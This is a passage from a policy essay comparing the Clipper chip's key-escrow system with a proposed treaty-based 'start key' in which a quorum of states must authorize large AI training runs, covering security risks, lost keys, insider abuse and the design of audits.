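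NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, held one part of each key, and an office of the Treasury held the other. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes the precautions as they stood in mid-1994. Officers from both agencies watched the chips being programmed in a secure room, at up to about 120 an hour. If an agency's only officer had to step out, everyone left, and the room could not reopen until both agencies were present. Each agency took away four copies of its key parts on floppy disks and stored them in two separate safes.

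For a wiretap, officers from both agencies would carry disks to the police. A special machine would combine the key parts, decrypt the calls, and later send both agencies confirmation that it had erased the key. Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers, but they stated that they had not assessed how effective the safeguards would be.

The standard required each agent to generate its part of the unit key independently. In practice, according to Denning and Smid, one workstation generated the whole key and both parts from random numbers that the agents had supplied. The workstation was therefore a dealer and could leak every key, as the dealer in Shamir's scheme can. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) acknowledged that the chip itself did not enforce two-party control, which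 depended on administrative rules.

Start-key chips would avoid this problem because they store only the states' public keys, which nobody has to keep secret. A chip also needs a secret key to sign its attestations, but the states have no reason to keep a copy of it.

In 1994, Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way to evade the government's access. While testing a related NSA device, he discovered that the receiving chip's check on the access field was too short. A modified device could therefore find a false field that the other chip would accept but the police could not use, so its owner could use Skipjack without being open to wiretaps.

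Denning and Smid replied that finding a false field would take about 42 minutes on average, too long for a live phone call, and that later devices could lock up after too many bad attempts. NIST (1994) maintained that the system still met its basic design objective. Even so, the flaw is relevant to a start key because Blaze attacked the part of the chip meant to make its owner comply, without stealing a key or breaking the cipher. A full-length signature would be far too long to guess, but other parts of a chip's lock could have similar flaws.

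### Why Clipper failed

Weak cryptography was probably the least important reason key escrow failed. The outside experts who examined the Skipjack cipher found no significant weakness, though the public could not check their work because the cipher was secret. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a more robust access field.

Placing both agents in one government was a more basic fault. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that both agencies answered to the President, and that the Treasury had some power to conduct wiretaps itself. If each agency had an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a given key, the chance that both would do so would be 0.25%. If there were also a 1% chance that an improper White House order would make both release it, the total would be about 1.2%. Adding more agencies under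 the same President could not bring the total below 1%.

The scheme improves on Clipper because its seven states belong to rival blocs and have no common superior, as Clipper's two agencies did. The improvement would be smaller if a bloc's leader could give its allies orders, because their three keys would then be no more independent than Clipper's agencies were.

The chip also had little appeal abroad. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy it for secure communications, because the US government had openly announced that it could listen in. The cipher was also secret, so foreign buyers could not examine it for hidden weaknesses.

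In the United States, nearly all the companies and individuals who commented on the draft standard opposed it, though their comments were less independent than the number suggests, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298. Sales were also poor. By early 1996, AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure phone devices, some of which did not contain a Clipper chip. According to Blaze, no other company ever made a full product based on the system.

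Customers had little reason to want Clipper. It gave them strong encryption but needed special hardware, and software was starting to provide strong encryption almost free. The access field helped only the police. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, yet criminals could still use other products.

The government then tried to use export controls to create demand for key escrow. Under draft rules from 1995, companies could export stronger encryption software if it would not work until an approved agent held its keys. As with a start key, use depended on outside parties, but a user needed them only once. The government gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed its export rules. *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* reports that NIST withdrew the obsolete standard in October 2015, ostensibly because it relied on Skipjack,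 which the government no longer approved.

Developers are unlikely to want a start key either, so governments would have to make it compulsory. This should be easier than it was with encryption, because anyone could write encryption software but only a few companies can make leading AI chips. However, some governments might not want the lock, and they can build up chip industries that leave it out.

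### The classic objections to escrow

Eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze and Benaloh, assessed the government's escrow plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). All eleven joined four others to revisit the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), when police again asked for guaranteed access. They argued that access systems add complexity, which causes security flaws, and that stores of keys become concentrated targets. They also asked which governments should have access when a service has users in many countries.

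The objection about complexity also applies to a start key, though the difficulty is in licensing and securing the chips rather than in handling requests. A national escrow system would have to connect a vast number of users and products with many police forces, and Clipper's designers wanted police to be able to decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request. Seven states might handle a few dozen requests a year and take 40 days over each, leaving plenty of time for checks. But the example run alone would need 1.3 million licences, since each of its 100,000 chips would need 13 weekly renewals. The chips would also need locks, attestation and compute accounting, which nobody has tested together at this scale.

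The other risks depend on what a thief can do with a key and what happens when one is lost:

| | Key escrow | Start key |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gains from enough keys or key parts | Old recordings as well as new messages | Power to start runs on chips the thief can use |
| How others might notice | Perhaps never | A large cluster, or an authorization nobody recognizes |
| How long the keys need protection | As long as the data is sensitive | As long as any chip accepts them |
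| What happens if they are lost | Police lose access, but users can carry on | New runs stop, even lawful ones |

The National Research Council called a small number of escrow agents a "big, fat target" because each would hold so many valuable keys. Someone who stole a Clipper chip's unit key could decrypt every recorded call the chip had ever made, in private and on one computer. A stolen signing key reveals no past data, and using a stolen quorum of these keys takes a great deal of hardware. If each chip uses 1,200 watts, the example cluster needs 120 megawatts for the chips alone. Using that much power is hard to hide, although a smaller or slower cluster would be less conspicuous.

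Escrow also makes users less secure than the same encryption would without it. By contrast, if a thief uses a stolen quorum of keys to start a forbidden run, the world is roughly where it would have been with unlocked chips, except that states may have relaxed other precautions because they trusted the lock. A thief who can also change the list of keys could leave the world worse off than that by shutting the rightful holders out.

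Keeping keys safe for years remains a problem. The stolen Microsoft key from 2016 was still useful in 2023 because Microsoft's systems accepted it. The states can make an old signing key harmless by having every chip reject it, but an old escrow key can still decrypt old recordings. Under the government's draft rules, agents were to keep escrow keys for as long as an investigation might need them.

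The scheme also shares key escrow's risk of insider abuse. An escrow official could secretly copy keys, and a signing official could approve a run without the government's consent. The signing official is easier to catch than the escrow official if chips accept only authorizations recorded in a public log.

States could settle much of the jurisdiction problem in advance with a treaty that names the keyholders and the runs that need their approval. But they would have to accept foreign keyholders, which the United States rejected in the 1990s when its draft rules barred foreign countries from acting as escrow agents for products sold there. A start key would give foreign governments a say over American training runs and perhaps let them see American companies' plans.

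Losing keys would be much more dangerous with a start key than with key escrow. If both Clipper agencies had lost their disks, people could still have made encrypted calls. Under the 5-of-7 rule, three lost keys would stop all new runs unless the states had kept separate list keys. Clipper's agencies kept four copies of each key part so that they could decrypt an occasional wiretap, while the key-holding states would have to protect an entire industry's ability to start large runs.

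Abelson and colleagues said in a 1998 revision of their report, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, that supporters of key recovery had to show that its benefits outweighed its substantial risks and costs. It seems fair to ask the same of a start key's supporters. They can claim a larger benefit if the key prevents a catastrophe, but without a prototype they have little evidence about its costs.

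### Disputes over lawful access since 2024

In 2024, American investigators discovered that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US phone companies. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

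The phone companies did not hold escrowed keys, but the case supports the warning about concentrated targets, because a system that gathers sensitive information for the police is also useful to spies. In a start-key system, the most similar target may be the requests. Seven governments would hold confidential plans for the world's largest training runs, and a spy would need to break into only one government's systems to get them. This is another reason to leave the detailed plans to a joint review team.

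Britain's dispute with Apple was about access to stored data. Early in 2025, the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups that Apple could not read. The government would neither confirm nor deny the order. Apple stopped offering that encryption to new British users in February, and in April a tribunal refused to keep the basic details of the resulting case secret. The US Director of National Intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users' data.

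A host state might similarly order a chip company to weaken a lock and forbid it from telling anyone. The treaty should therefore outlaw such secret orders, and requiring a quorum to sign new firmware would help enforce the ban.

Three decades after Clipper, governments still want access to encrypted data and have not settled on a method that most security researchers accept. The European Union is still looking for a workable one. In June 2025, the European Commission published a roadmap on law enforcement access to data, in which it promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption in 2026.

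### Kinds of escrow that work

Key recovery is routine when the people who bear its risks also benefit from it. A company that encrypts its files needs a way to open them if an employee leaves or forgets a password. The National Research Council describes several products from the 1990s that provided one. Nortel's Entrust gave a network administrator access to every user's encrypted files. An RSA product could split a master recovery key among as many as 255 trustees under a threshold scheme. Today, companies commonly store recovery keys for their employees' encrypted laptops.

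A company that puts its keys in escrow owns the files, chooses the keyholders and suffers if they fail. A key-holding state may lose nothing when it delays a rival's training run, so a treaty would have to give it a reason to protect its key and respond promptly. For example, the treaty could make a state pay for each idle day if it held up a run by losing its key or failing to respond without explanation. States would still need the right to refuse a run on stated safety grounds without paying.

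The National Research Council wanted escrow agents to be accountable for releasing keys improperly and for refusing proper requests. But Clipper's rules set no specific penalties, and people whose calls the police had decrypted could not use a breach of the procedures to challenge the evidence in court.

Owners of hardware security modules also make backups, usually by copying an encrypted key to a second device. Opening the backup may require several staff members with smart cards. This works well because the same organization controls both devices and can test them. An untested backup may be useless because a card is missing or nobody remembers a password. States that keep backups should practice restoring them at least once a year, with observers from another bloc who can confirm the result without seeing the key.

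Software escrow is meant to protect a customer if its supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining an important program. The supplier deposits the source code with a neutral agent, under a contract that specifies when the agent must release it. Careful customers also pay the agent to check that the deposit is complete, for example by building a working program from it. Otherwise, a customer might learn that an essential file is missing only after the supplier has failed.

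Key-holding states could borrow the practice of agreeing on conditions before a dispute. Their treaty should specify, for example, who takes over a state's seat if its government collapses, and what evidence is enough to treat a key as lost. The condition "if the state misses three monthly test signatures in a row" would leave less room for argument than "if the state can no longer perform its duties".

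Clipper's procedures are a useful model for audits. When a wiretap ended, both agencies expected confirmation that the police machine had erased the key, and they had to alert the Justice Department if none arrived. Start-key auditors could expect a closing report for every authorization, showing the compute used and confirming that the chips had stopped accepting its licences. A missing report would prompt an inspection even if nobody had complained.

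### When a start key becomes escrow

A start-key system would contain real escrow if the states used threshold decryption to control a run. Suppose a developer had to encrypt its training code or a model's weights so that unlocking them required any five of seven states. Those five could then read the code or weights as well as permit their use. A thief who obtained five shares could open any old copies of the encrypted files, and refreshing the shares afterwards would not help. If three states lost their shares, the files might be permanently inaccessible. The developer could keep an unencrypted copy in case of loss, but it could then train without permission.

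Almost all of Abelson and colleagues' objections would apply to such a design. Signatures avoid most of these problems, so the states should use them to authorize runs and use decryption only when someone needs to read encrypted data.

One such case is the training transcript, which inspectors may need months after a run, when a dishonest developer might claim to have lost it. The developer could encrypt a copy during training, leave the encrypted file with the neutral state, and split the decryption key among all seven states. The treaty would allow decryption only after a specified event, such as a weight snapshot that did not match the declared run. Two states from each bloc would have to agree, and only the joint inspection team would read the file.

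This would be escrow in the ordinary commercial sense, with a known deposit and agreed conditions for release. The states should use a different decryption key for each run, so that a stolen key would expose only one developer's secrets. They should destroy the key and the file once the time for disputes has passed.
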